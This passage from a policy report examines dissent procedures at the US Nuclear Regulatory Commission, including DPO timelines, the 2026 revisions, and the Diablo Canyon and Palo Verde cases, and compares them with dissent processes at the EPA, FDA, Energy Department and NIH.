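| Panel report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| **Total for a DPO** | **135** |
| Screening of an appeal | 5 |
| Manager's statement of views | 10 |
| Decision on the appeal | 60 |
| **Total for an appeal** | **77** |

The three steps of the appeal add up to 75 days, and the remaining two days are presumably for forwarding the paperwork. If every step took its full time, an employee who lost at both levels would wait 227 business days, or more than ten months, including the 15 days for filing the appeal. The process could take longer, because these are goals, not deadlines. Taking more than 135 days requires approval from the director of the Office of Enforcement.

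### The employee must carry out the decision

An employee who files a DPO must still perform assigned tasks that follow from the final decision, and the same rule applies to non-concurrence. If the battery scientist lost, a manager could require that scientist to draft safety guidance using the figure of two failures in 196 trials.

This rule makes the program much easier for managers to accept. If every dissenter could refuse to work on a disputed project, a small technical office might be unable to finish controversial work, and managers would have a strong reason to discourage DPOs. The rule is hardest on employees who believe they are helping to do something unsafe. They can report a safety concern to the Commission, the inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel whether or not they use the program, but the program gives them no right to withdraw from the work.

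A DPO also doesn't suspend the agency's position, which has already taken effect by the time anyone can file. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials should act as appropriate without waiting for the panel if a DPO appears to raise an immediate danger to public health or safety, or may bear directly on a pending Commission decision. Otherwise, the disputed document could remain in use for the full 135 days or longer. Employees who notice a problem in a draft therefore have a good reason to non-concur then instead of waiting to file a DPO.

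### What goes on file

The file may be the most valuable part of the procedure for people who expect to lose. It contains at least the DPO, the memorandum that created the panel, the panel's report, the decision, and any appeal papers. The agency keeps it for 30 years. Every closed case, public or not, appears on the internal website, although the agency can restrict access to sensitive files.

If staff send the Commission a document associated with a DPO, they must enclose the case file, although the official who signs the document can choose not to mention the DPO in the text. If the NRC seeks public comment on a document with a publicly available DPO, the Federal Register notice must refer to the DPO and give the file's reference number. The NRC thus has an easily checked filing rule for what the White House's 2022 report only recommended.

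When the case closes, the program manager asks the employee whether management should consider releasing the file to the public. The employee can ask to have his or her name removed. Management then aims to review the file within 10 business days. The manager who decided the DPO makes the final decision on which parts to release, consulting the agency's lawyers as necessary. That manager has a personal stake in the decision if the panel's report was unflattering. If the employee prefers to keep the file private, it may still become public because anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

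### The revision of March 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear energy, Congress directed the NRC to look for ways to improve its oversight and inspections, including by updating the DPO process so that its effects on decisions and schedules are "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". The NRC submitted its report, *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs*, to Congress in July 2025.

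President Trump's Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC, added more general pressure. In a passage the NRC has quoted, the order includes facilitating nuclear power in the agency's mission, alongside reactor safety. Outside groups also favored a lighter process. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, argued in a workshop report that the agency must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources".

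The NRC introduced its revised program on March 6, 2026. The revised directive does not appear to be public, and the fullest account is Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), which draws on an interview with Mike King, the executive director for operations. He described four main changes:

- **Shorter goals.** The NRC now aims to complete non-concurrences in 11 to 15 business days, depending on their significance, and DPOs in 11 to 21.
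- **A safety screening tool.** It ranks each issue by its safety significance, and the more significant ones get more resources.
- **A check for repeat issues.** Before starting a review, staff find out whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. If it has, they do not review it again.
- **Dedicated staff.** People assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. Previously they did it on top of their normal jobs.

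The 2004 and 2023 directives already had a version of the check for repeats, excluding issues that had been through the program. Both made an exception for significant new information. It matters whether the NRC has kept this exception, because without it the agency could refuse to reconsider a question about battery failures even after another 200 tests.

The time goals are a much bigger change. They are shorter than any the program has had since at least the late 1990s:

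| Rules | Goal for a decision | Approximate weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2004, for a "view" | 49 calendar days | 7 |
| 2004, routine case | 60 calendar days | 9 |
| 2004, complex case | 120 calendar days | 17 |
| 2023 | 135 business days | 27 |
| 2026 | 11 to 21 business days | 2 to 4 |

The NRC has also replaced its flexible schedule for non-concurrences with a target of 15 days. They had historically taken 59 business days, according to Nuclear News. Under the 2020 directive, managers were to adjust a document's schedule to allow adequate time for the objection. The new target could mean that the objection has to fit the document's schedule instead.

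### Is three or four weeks enough?

King argued for faster reviews, saying that the agency had been "pretty slow" to resolve disagreements and that many of them were not very important for safety. The program handles about ten cases a year or fewer, so it delays only a tiny share of the NRC's decisions, though it can delay those considerably. King said the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

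Dissenters also benefit from quick reviews, because a correction that arrives after ten months may come too late to have any effect. One filer told the 2002 panel that a review lasting more than 60 days makes the issue seem unimportant. The panel agreed that delays could damage staff attitudes and the agency's safety culture, and it wanted all DPOs to have high priority.

But the same panel concluded that 49 calendar days was too short for complex cases. The agency had frequently missed that goal, and several managers had called it unrealistic. The longest of the new goals, 21 business days, is about 29 calendar days. In the 2023 directive, the NRC cautioned against a "schedule-driven process" that doesn't account for an issue's significance and complexity.

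Dedicated staff could complete reviews much faster. The 2002 panel found that reviews were late partly because panel members and managers gave them low priority. A panel member who spent one day a week on a case would do only 15 days of work in the 75 business days allowed for the report. Someone working full time could do that in three weeks.

Other parts of the process don't get faster when people work full time. Under the 2023 rules, the employee had up to 10 business days to comment on the summary of issues, which is almost half of the new maximum. Outside experts and advisory committees have their own schedules. The manager had 30 business days to make a decision, which is longer than the entire procedure is now supposed to take. The NRC must therefore have shortened or dropped some steps, or it will need many extensions. It is unclear from King's interview whether the NRC kept the features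 that gave the employee some influence over the review, namely the panel, the employee's nominee, the agreed summary and the appeal.

The screening tool raises another problem because a dispute's safety significance differs from its complexity. The 2023 form had a separate rating for each. A dispute over a statistical method, for example, might have little effect on safety and still take experts two months to resolve. The ADVANCE Act supports devoting fewer resources to such a case, and the agency can reasonably do so as long as it does not present a quick answer as a full review.

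Ranking is harder when an engineer files a DPO because they think the agency has underestimated a safety risk. If the tool relies on the agency's existing estimate, the issue will rank low and get few resources, and the review will be less likely to discover that the estimate was wrong. The NRC could avoid this by ranking an issue on the assumption that the employee is right. Nuclear News does not report which approach the tool takes.

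There is little evidence yet on how the new process performs. By March 2026 the NRC had tried it on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days to complete, compared with 59 historically. Staff can therefore resolve some disagreements quickly, but it is still unclear how they would handle a difficult one. Neither pilot was a DPO, which gets a longer and more independent review.

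The procedure is likely to face harder cases as the NRC rewrites much of its rulebook under Executive Order 14300. The 27 rulemakings include a proposal to replace the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with fixed thresholds. A scientist who disputed the evidence for such a threshold could hardly get a thorough review in four weeks.

In a letter of September 18, 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and DPO about its actions under the order, together with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). These documents would show how carefully managers are answering under the new time goals, though Kaptur and Murray did not criticize the goals themselves.

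## What the nuclear procedure has changed and what happened to those who used it

NRC employees file only a handful of DPOs a year, and the agency does not appear to have published how many changed a decision. In the two best-documented cases the employee lost, but outsiders learned things about the decision from the file that they would not otherwise have known. Surveys show that many staff worry that filing would hurt their careers. There is less evidence that it does, though the NRC's inspector general has substantiated some complaints.

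### How many people file, and how long they wait

Staff filed 28 DPOs between 2004 and late 2014, or two to three a year, as the NRC (2014) reported on its public blog. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) gives later counts, which include non-concurrences:

| Year | DPOs | Non-concurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015 | 1 | 13 |
| 2016 | 4 | 22 |
| 2017 | 11 | 16 |
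| 2018, to August 31 | 4 | 4 |

From 2014 to 2017, staff used the two procedures about 20 times a year in total. By 2026 they were using them about ten times a year or fewer, according to Nuclear News, so use seems to have fallen by at least half.

This could mean that staff now settle more disagreements informally, or that fewer think filing is worth the trouble. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review for the NRC's Office of Enforcement, concluded that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and so does not measure how well the procedures work. Morale at the agency has declined. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, report that the NRC ranked first among federal agencies of its size as a place to work from 2007 to 2010 and 23rd out of 26 in 2023.

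Reviews have often taken much longer than the agency intended. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) covered five years of files from seven offices. Only one office met the 49-day goal for a differing professional view, which was then the first stage of the procedure. The offices' averages ranged from 45 to 198 days.

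DPOs took about 200 days on average, but the auditors left two cases out of that figure. One had lasted five years, and the other was still open after six. Including both would have raised the average to more than 900 days. Only five of the 27 filers the auditors interviewed said anyone had notified them of a delay.

### A reversal, and some findings that led nowhere

The same audit contains the clearest example of a changed decision, though it does not identify the people or the technical issue. A panel rejected an employee's differing professional view. Its members reported to a director who disagreed with the employee. The employee then filed a DPO, and a second panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the decision.

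The reversal suggests that the choice of panel members can determine the result. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended keeping people with authority over the filer off panels, and the 2023 directive does so. But according to the audit, the members of the first panel were subordinates of a manager who had taken a side, and the directive would still let such a subordinate serve as an ordinary panel member.

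A favorable finding does not always lead to action. In another case, a panel rejected the employee's technical argument but found flaws in the program and recommended improvements. The office director agreed, but the division director responsible for the changes ignored them. A former employee told the auditors that six years after his DPO closed, the agency had still not figured out how to implement the resolution. He also complained that one panel member had in effect checked his own calculations.

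More recent evidence on results comes mainly from the filers. In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 DPO filers who still worked there, and seven of the nine who replied said the process had added value to the final decision. In 2018 Harrison recommended that the agency track which cases had made a positive difference, which suggests it was not doing so systematically.

Managers have long argued that the process should not be judged by whether it reverses decisions. The executive director for operations wrote in a 2000 reply to the audit that the process "is about disclosure, not about consensus", and that the agency should judge it by how accurately, completely and promptly it airs a disagreement. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if no filing ever changed a decision.

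Some filers want little more than disclosure. In a 2013 non-concurrence, NRC staff asked only to add three paragraphs of clarification to an assessment of licensing issues for a new type of reactor. But disclosure is not enough when a correct objection concerns safety. Harrison says the agency must avoid cases where an employee with a sound objection stays silent, or files it and nothing changes.

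### The Diablo Canyon earthquake dispute

Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, sent the agency a new study of the local geology. Peck's *Differing Professional Opinion* on the plant's seismic issues relied on the company's conclusion that three nearby faults could produce significantly stronger shaking than the plant's design assumed. He argued that the NRC's response was inconsistent with its regulations and the plant's license.

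According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, Peck noted no immediate or significant safety problem but believed that operating the plant outside its design limits eroded its safety margins. He wanted the owner to go through a license amendment and, according to New Times, a local newspaper, argued that the plant should close in the meantime.

He first filed a non-concurrence and then a DPO. The NRC received the DPO on July 19, 2013, and accepted it by the end of the month, according to Pedersen's *Differing Professional Opinion Involving Diablo Canyon Seismic Issues*. A panel ruled against him, and the executive director for operations upheld the agency's position in September 2014. The case took almost 14 months, while the rules at the time set a goal of 120 calendar days for a complex case, not counting any appeal.

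The campaign group Friends of the Earth had already obtained the DPO and posted it online. The group's *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) accused the NRC of suppressing the document for more than a year. The agency normally considers releasing a file only after a case closes, so the delay was not necessarily deliberate concealment. Once the executive director had decided, staff hurried to publish the file, and internal NRC emails show they expected a lot of public interest.

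The agency's written reasons for rejecting Peck's argument then gave its opponents something specific to challenge. In *Petitioner's Filing of the Underlying Decision From Which the Petition Arises* (2014), Friends of the Earth told a federal appeals court that the NRC had approved a revision of the plant's safety analysis without the required license amendment proceeding. It said that the panel's report on Peck's DPO was the first public evidence of this approval.

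Whether Peck was right is still disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* argued that he was, and that the owner had used methods the NRC did not accept. Later seismic research can show whether the plant would survive a strong earthquake, but not whether the NRC should have required a license amendment, which was Peck's main question.

By the time the case closed, Peck was working as a technical instructor at the NRC. The move alone is not evidence of reprisal, because resident inspectors serve limited tours at a plant.

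### Two objections at Palo Verde

Seniority does not guarantee a filer's success either. Troy Pruett had worked at the NRC for nearly 25 years and ran the division that oversaw resident inspectors at every plant in one of its regions, including Palo Verde in Arizona. He filed two DPOs after one of a Palo Verde reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test.

The license allowed the reactor to run for up to ten days with one generator. NRC staff extended this limit to 21 days and then to 62. Pruett argued that both extensions departed from the agency's regulations, procedures and practices. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) gives the fullest account. Lochbaum was a critic who ran the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists at the time.

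The panel had four members, one of them from Pruett's list of candidates. It did not reach a unanimous view, but the majority concluded that the staff had been right to approve the extensions. The panel also made 18 observations, several of which supported Pruett:

- NRC guidance told staff not to review requests to run for more than 14 days without a generator, and they had not explained why they departed from it.
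- The NRC had turned down a 65-day request from another plant, D.C. Cook, and the panel found no discernible difference between the two requests.
- The owner's risk estimate assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service during the repair.
- Staff had not independently checked the owner's risk estimate before granting the first extension.

Lochbaum could not understand how the panel reached its conclusion after making these observations. The majority may have thought the extensions were safe enough, even though the staff had justified them badly. That could explain most of the observations, but not why the same guidance had led to the opposite decision at D.C. Cook.

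The longer extension had very probably expired before the panel reported in June 2017, so a ruling for Pruett would have come too late to affect the reactor. It would mainly have helped in future cases, and several of the panel's recommendations were for clearer guidance on similar requests. The NRC published the decision that July, about three weeks after making it, along with the DPOs and the panel's report.

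### What staff report about reprisal

The 2000 audit is still the most detailed public account of how NRC staff saw the consequences of filing. The NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 59 people who had taken part in the procedures, including the 27 filers. Sixteen of the filers believed that filing leads to some form of retaliation. Eighteen of the 59 described a total of 30 incidents that they saw as retaliation or as having discouraged them.

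These 30 incidents are not all reprisals in the usual sense. Roughly 13 involve direct harm to someone's position or career:

- damage to a performance appraisal or career (4)
- an investigation or allegation of wrongdoing against staff who raised the issue (3)
- removal from an area of expertise (2)
- a hostile environment with lost job opportunities (2)
- denial of extra training (1)
- having to report to the person whom the filing concerned (1)

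The other 17 are mostly complaints about poor handling, such as late decisions, issues the panel did not address and managers who offered no support. The auditors recorded what people perceived and did not establish how many incidents were retaliation. Still, the perceptions affected behavior. One veteran employee, who was not afraid for himself, had advised a newer colleague not to file. But 18 of the 27 filers said they would use the program again, and three said they never would.

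Later surveys reached far more people, most of whom had never filed. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes surveys that the inspector general commissioned in 2005 (2,269 respondents), 2009 (3,404) and 2012 (2,981). Awareness of the procedures rose from 82 percent in 2005 to 91 percent in 2012. In figures the NRC published in 2014, 15 percent of staff would be unwilling to use the DPO process. Eighteen percent worried that using it could affect their careers and 46 percent were unsure, which left only about a third confident that filing was safe.

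Fifteen percent of NRC staff would be unwilling to raise a safety concern through a DPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) reverses this figure, stating that only 15 percent would be willing. Lochbaum had reported it correctly two years earlier and put the share willing to use the agency's formal procedures at 69 percent.

The same summary also reports, without a source, that 13 percent of staff in 2015 could not disclose a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal, and that 53 percent said their co-workers would not use the non-concurrence process. The wording of the first resembles a question in the government's annual employee survey, but it concerns lawbreaking, not technical dissent. The second measures what people expect of their colleagues, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Neither is a good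 substitute for the inspector general's figures.

Lochbaum also compared the NRC with Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that the agency kept shut until 2004, partly because of its poor safety culture. At the plant, 70 percent of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, close to the 69 percent of NRC staff who would use the formal procedures. The two figures measure different things, since someone may be willing to tell a manager about a problem but reluctant to file a formal objection. The comparison is still awkward for the NRC, which expects the companies it regulates to protect dissent.

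Two surveys of people who had objected produced opposite results. In one, the NRC's 2014 survey, eight of the nine DPO filers who answered said the agency had treated them fairly, and six had received an award. But the survey covered only people who still worked there, so it would have missed anyone who left because of a bad experience.

The other survey apparently covered non-concurrences. Three-quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 percent thought they had lost a promotion, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32 percent believed that the agency fully considered their views. The group was probably small, since staff filed only 12 non-concurrences that year.

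Non-concurrences get a less independent review, which may partly explain the difference. The Office of Enforcement's report on non-concurrences also noted that the inspector general had substantiated several of the claims about performance reviews. This is stronger evidence than a survey of perceptions, but Government Executive does not report whether investigators found that the objections had caused the poor reviews.

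The NRC returned to the subject in 2016, when it ordered a study. Pedersen (2018) completed the report, *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns*, in January 2018, shortly before retiring. She had managed the DPO and non-concurrence programs for many years, so she knew the cases unusually well but was also judging programs she had run. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) took the 100-page study as confirmation that staff were afraid to speak up.

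In June 2018 the executive director for operations assigned follow-up work in response to the study. Congress then required a progress report in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, and the NRC chairman submitted it in April 2019 (Svinicki 2019, *Letter to the Honorable John Barrasso, et. al., from Chairman Svinicki*).

A separate project to improve the procedures began in March 2018. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns from surveys, written comments and interviews with staff, managers and outside groups, and sorted them into 24 categories. Filers mostly worried about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly worried about how much time the cases took. He said the project's biggest challenge was to make the procedures more effective while using fewer staff hours.

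Harrison traced many of the worst problems to poor interpersonal skills and recommended using an ombudsman, or someone with similar skills, to resolve conflicts and talk to participants after each case. He also proposed ratings for urgency, safety significance and complexity, and expert teams to assess new DPOs. The 2023 directive includes both. He advised against making DPOs harder to file and suggested simpler reviews for less important issues instead.

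### The complaint that minor disputes take too much time

Participants at a closed Nuclear Innovation Alliance workshop in June 2025 discussed the case for simpler reviews more fully. Lutz and Cole's report draws on discussions and interviews with former NRC employees. Participants complained that DPOs could drag on for years and take people away from more important safety work. The agency had historically given all DPOs equal weight, regardless of risk. One participant blamed managers who "aren't technical enough to quash staff", which would make slow reviews at least partly a management failure.

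Of the group's 26 former positions listed in the report, 20 were commissioner, executive or other management posts. Harrison had found that such people care most about efficiency, so their complaints are not surprising. Their defense of the procedures is more telling. A former branch chief said many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without DPOs, and another participant said, "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO."

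Little data exists on how many staff hours the procedures take. In 2018 Harrison found evidence of delays in the tracking systems, but the agency was not recording hours, and Harrison recommended that it start. A rough estimate suggests the total is small. If all ten filings a year were DPOs, and three panel members each spent 15 working days on every case, the panels would need 450 working days a year, or about two full-time employees. Even several times that amount would be modest for an agency where almost 3,000 people answered the 2012 survey.

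The complaint is more convincing when it is about delays to particular decisions, mainly those held up by a non-concurrence. A company waiting for a license can fairly complain if the dispute makes no difference to safety.

Lutz and Cole suggest borrowing from a procedure that lets NRC inspectors stop pursuing a question about a plant's license once they determine that it has very low safety significance. The inspectors must write down their reasons and can reopen the question if new information appears. Applied to dissent, the procedure would preserve a record with little effort, and it would suit filers who only want their view on file. A former commissioner told the workshop that "risk is in the eye of the beholder," and the procedure, like the 2026 screening tool, would be less suitable where the dispute is about how large the risk is.

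The workshop report also recommends that DPO filers confirm a summary of their concerns before the review goes ahead. The 2023 directive already provided for an agreed summary, so the participants may have been describing older practice.

### Dissent while the NRC rewrites its rules

NRC staff have used non-concurrence during the agency's current reforms, but the public can see very little of what they objected to. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) asked the Commission in February to approve changes to reactor inspections. Together with changes the Commission had already approved, these would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent.

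The non-concurrence concerned a narrower part of the plan, the threshold for treating an inspection finding as more than minor. King's paper proposed adjusting this threshold so that staff would apply it more consistently. It said the change would affect only how the agency documents findings of very low safety significance, and that companies would still have to correct violations.

The commissioners received the objection and management's response in an enclosure that the NRC did not plan to release. The public paper shows that someone disagreed about the test, but not why, or whether the objection changed the proposal. The filer may have wanted the enclosure withheld, because a public file can draw unwanted attention.

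In a September 2026 letter, Representative Kaptur and Senator Murray requested such files for Congress, including the dissents and management's responses. They also requested the commissioners' vote sheets and letters from the agency's independent advisory committee on reactor safety. According to the letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, the NRC's reform effort includes 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. With these records, congressional staff could see whether outside experts shared an employee's concern and whether the commissioners considered it.

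Kaptur and Murray requested every non-concurrence and DPO related to the reforms, including any whose authors wanted to keep them private, and did not ask the NRC to remove names. They asked for an answer within 15 days, by October 3, but no reply appears to be public. The NRC had answered an earlier letter from Murray in about three weeks. In that reply, dated August 21, it refused to extend the 45-day comment period on its proposed radiation rules.

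## Differing scientific opinion procedures at other agencies

Like the NRC, the FDA and the Department of Energy have formal procedures for technical dissent; theirs end in a decision by a senior official. The EPA recommends a series of steps but does not guarantee a ruling, and NIH had a similar but shorter text for less than three months. In a well-known dispute at the FDA, a senior reviewer lost an appeal over a muscular dystrophy drug, but the public could read his argument. In another well-known dispute, EPA managers retaliated against scientists who objected to changes in chemical risk assessments.

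### The EPA's staged discussions

EPA's *Approaches for Expressing and Resolving Differing Scientific Opinions* (2020) covers disagreements about data, interpretations and conclusions, but not about policy. It is meant for employees who have contributed expertise to a scientific product that may inform an EPA decision. An in-house expert outside the team can also raise a concern, but contractors and other outsiders cannot use the process. The recommended steps are:

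1. The team discusses the disagreement and tries to settle it, or at least to agree on how to present both views.
2. The team invites other experts, ideally people whom both sides consider impartial.
3. The manager responsible for the product moderates, or asks another manager to do it.
4. A deputy scientific integrity official suggests further approaches, moderates or brings in a mediator. Each program office and region has one of these deputies, and staff who can't use theirs can go to the agency's top integrity official.
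5. If nobody can break the deadlock, the responsible manager consults the official who will make the policy decision. They either send the question to peer review or give the policy maker a written account of the disagreement.

No one in this sequence has to rule on who is right. The integrity officials are there to help with the process, "not to decide the science".

The EPA's underlying 2012 policy is firmer, stating that opinions the staff can't resolve "will be addressed during scientific peer review". The EPA weakened this commitment in its 2020 document, which states twice that it creates no right to peer review. The White House's 2023 model policy used similar language to the 2012 policy but made peer review optional.

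EPA requires little paperwork and suggests that dissenters model their submissions on letters in scientific journals, which are often limited to 500 words plus a table or figure. An employee who fears the consequences of dissenting can ask the integrity official for a proxy to argue the case. As at the NRC, a submission can be confidential but not anonymous.

The main limitation of the EPA's process is that it applies only while a product is under development or review, whereas an NRC employee can file a DPO only once the agency has established its position. In one of the EPA's worked examples, a regional scientist disagrees with a chemical assessment that headquarters finished five years earlier. The scientist may tell managers about the disagreement but cannot start the process. A member of the battery team could therefore use the EPA's process to contest the exclusion of the four failures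 while the report is a draft, but not after it is published.

In another example, a senior manager who is also an expert changes a key conclusion just before peer review, then warns the protesting team that its objection borders on insubordination. The EPA says that a differing scientific opinion "is never insubordination" and that reviewers could be asked to judge both conclusions. This is good advice if the manager had a scientific reason for the change, but otherwise the change is interference, and treating the two conclusions as rival opinions gives the manager's version too much credit.

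EPA's *Approaches for Expressing and Resolving Differing Scientific Opinions* is probably still in force in late 2026. It supplements the agency's reinstated 2012 policy and predates the January 2021 cutoff in the White House order. Its web page was still online in December 2025.

### The FDA's two levels

The FDA requires each of its centers, which handle drugs, biologics, devices and other products, to have its own written procedure for scientific disputes. The agency-wide guide, FDA (2009), sets minimum standards for these procedures and adds an appeal to the commissioner. It is intended for serious disputes that could significantly affect public health, and excludes personnel matters and disputes about rulemaking or enforcement policy.

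At the first level of FDA's process, everyone in a review group, including the dissenter and the supervisors, should write a timely review of the disputed question. If informal discussion fails, the dispute moves up the center's management. If it isn't resolved at a lower level, the center director must issue a written decision. Each center sets its own deadline, and the director of the biologics center has 30 calendar days from receiving the complete file.

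A dispute does not normally delay the agency's work. The center director can postpone a regulatory decision only if the dispute raises substantial questions about a significant risk to public health and waiting would not itself harm the public. Staff can take urgent disputes with large consequences straight to the center director.

A dissenter has ten days to appeal the director's decision. A standing board chaired by the agency's chief scientist then reviews the case. Its members include the centers' ombudsmen, but those from the center in dispute are excluded from deliberations. The board should finish within 60 calendar days, and the commissioner should rule by day 90.

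In this appeal, the board checks only whether the center followed its procedure, considered all the relevant evidence and let the dissenter speak at every level. If the center did all three, its decision stands; otherwise, the commissioner can send the case back. According to one sentence in the FDA guide, the commissioner makes a final decision "about the issue under dispute", but the detailed instructions limit the ruling to how the center handled it, so an employee could lose the appeal even after proving that the center's decision was scientifically weak.

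The FDA's rule on records is stronger. A regulation requires the file on every significant decision to include significant "differences of opinion and their resolution", and a regulation is harder to undo than the guide. FDA also lets staff publish findings the agency disagrees with. They don't need a supervisor's approval, but they must present the views as their own and follow the agency's review process and the law.

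The FDA's procedure is still in force. The agency restated it in August 2025 in its policy on Gold Standard Science, and in September 2026 HHS cited it as evidence that the department builds skepticism into its decisions.

### The Energy Department's safety opinions

The differing professional opinion process in DOE Order 442.2 resembles the NRC's more than the EPA's. According to the EPA document, employees can use it to raise technical concerns about environment, safety and health that routine processes cannot resolve. Contractor employees can use it too, which matters because contractors run most of the department's laboratories and nuclear sites. A panel of technical experts reviews the concern, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal.

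The subject limit makes the process less useful for ordinary scientific disputes. If the battery team worked at an Energy Department laboratory, a scientist could file an opinion about the risk of fire in the test building. An objection to how the team calculated a failure rate would probably qualify only if the scientist could connect it to safety.

As of the EPA's 2020 survey of similar procedures, the department had last revised its order in October 2016. The department's order is a safety directive and predates Biden's memorandum, so the White House order on Gold Standard Science does not require the department to revoke it. That suggests it is still in force, although the department could have changed it for other reasons.

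### NIH's 88 days

*The Scientific Integrity Policy of the National Institutes of Health* (2024) told researchers with differing scientific opinions to talk to colleagues first and then, if necessary, consult a manager. A manager with a conflict of interest could pass the matter to someone more senior. If these steps failed, the team could ask for help from the office that oversees NIH's in-house research, or from the scientific integrity official if that office had a conflict.

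The policy stated that a dispute with a significant effect on public health or policy might need a "formal scientific dispute resolution process", but it did not create one. It provided no deadlines, panel or appeal for differing opinions. In contrast, NIH gave both sides a right of appeal when someone alleged a breach of scientific integrity. The best part of the policy was its list of acceptable outcomes, under which a team could adopt one view, do more research, find a theory that reconciled the two, or document the disagreement for policy makers and other scientists.

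NIH's scientific integrity policy took effect on December 30, 2024, and NIH withdrew it on March 28, 2025, in *Rescission of the Final Scientific Integrity Policy* (2025). The withdrawal did not affect the separate policies it cited, such as the process for settling authorship disputes. NIH staff are now covered by the policy of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which has similar informal steps. As first published, HHS's *Final Scientific Integrity Policy* (2024) let each division write its own procedure for differences of scientific opinion, so NIH could have restored its own procedure without the disputed language on diversity.

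### The procedures side by side

| Agency | Who may file | At what stage | Are reviewers independent? | Who decides | Appeal | Is the dissent published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Employees with relevant expertise | While a product is under development or review | Only if managers choose peer review | Nobody has to rule; unresolved views go to the policy maker | Only if staff did not follow the process or applied it unfairly | Not automatically |
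| FDA | Staff, as individuals, groups or whole offices | During review; an appeal follows the center director's decision | Not necessarily in the center; the appeal board excludes the center's own members | Center director on the science, commissioner on the process | Yes, within 10 days | Not automatically, but the decision file must record it |
| Energy Department | Employees and contractor employees | When routine processes have failed | A technical panel reviews the concern | A senior manager | Yes | Unclear |
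| NIH, 2024 policy (withdrawn) | Researchers engaged in the subject | As soon as the disagreement appears | No requirement | Not specified | None | Not automatically |
| NRC, 2023 rules | Nearly all employees, and contractors | After the agency has established a position | Mostly; panel members should not have shaped the position | Head of the office or region responsible | Yes, for employees | If management agrees, or after a records request |

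No agency in the table promises to publish a dissent. The most important difference between the agencies is whether someone must respond to it. An FDA center director and an NRC office head must each put a decision in writing, while an EPA manager can satisfy the rules by passing the disagreement up to a policy maker. EPA encourages, but does not require, the policy maker to tell the dissenter what was decided and why.

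### The eteplirsen appeal

Eteplirsen is a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which the body makes almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, had tested it on very few patients. In 12 boys with usable results, average dystrophin rose from 0.16 percent of the normal level to 0.44 percent after 48 weeks.

Nobody at the FDA disputed that this increase was small, but officials disagreed about whether it was "reasonably likely" to help patients. That is the legal standard for accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug while it gathers better evidence. Ellis Unger, who directed the office responsible for the review, thought the increase didn't meet the standard, but Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug center, disagreed and decided on July 14, 2016, to approve the drug.

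Unger appealed four days later. He argued that approval would lower the agency's standards and called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo" that would give families false hope. Woodcock based her case partly on the difficulty of studying a rare disease and on the argument that even a little more dystrophin might slow the damage.

The review board, led by acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, reported in about three weeks. It criticized the evidence for the drug and raised concerns about how early Woodcock had become involved in the review. It was also concerned about her attention to Sarepta's finances, since she had warned that the company might be unable to continue its research without an approval.

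Robert Califf, the commissioner, ruled on September 16. He concluded that Woodcock had considered the evidence and heard the opposing views, and he deferred to her scientific judgment. The FDA approved eteplirsen three days later and required Sarepta to run another trial. The appeal had taken 60 of the 90 days allowed.

Unger lost, but the FDA published his appeal, the board's report, Woodcock's reasoning and Califf's ruling in the approval file. Doctors and insurers could see how weak the evidence was and why the center director had accepted it anyway. Anthem, a large insurer, announced the following month that it would not cover the drug.

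The FDA posts its reviews of new drugs that it approves, but in 2016 it did not normally post reviews of those it rejected. If Unger had won and the drug had been rejected, the public would probably have seen much less of the argument.

The case also showed the weakness of an appeal limited to process. Four senior officials looked closely at the same small study, but the board's criticism of the evidence did not change the result because the center director had authority over the science. There is a reasonable argument for leaving that authority with the center, since a commissioner is a political appointee who cannot know every drug as well as the center does, and companies and patient groups would lobby commissioners who routinely reopened scientific decisions. But here the center director had overruled the office that reviewed the drug, so deferring to the center did not mean deferring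 to the people closest to the data.

### Retaliation in the new chemicals program

Before a company can make or import a new chemical, the EPA must review it, normally within 90 days. Its scientists assess the hazards, and managers are responsible for finishing the reviews on time. In the summer of 2021, scientists in the program complained publicly through PEER that managers had pressed them to remove hazards such as cancer and miscarriage from assessments, and had in some cases removed the information themselves.

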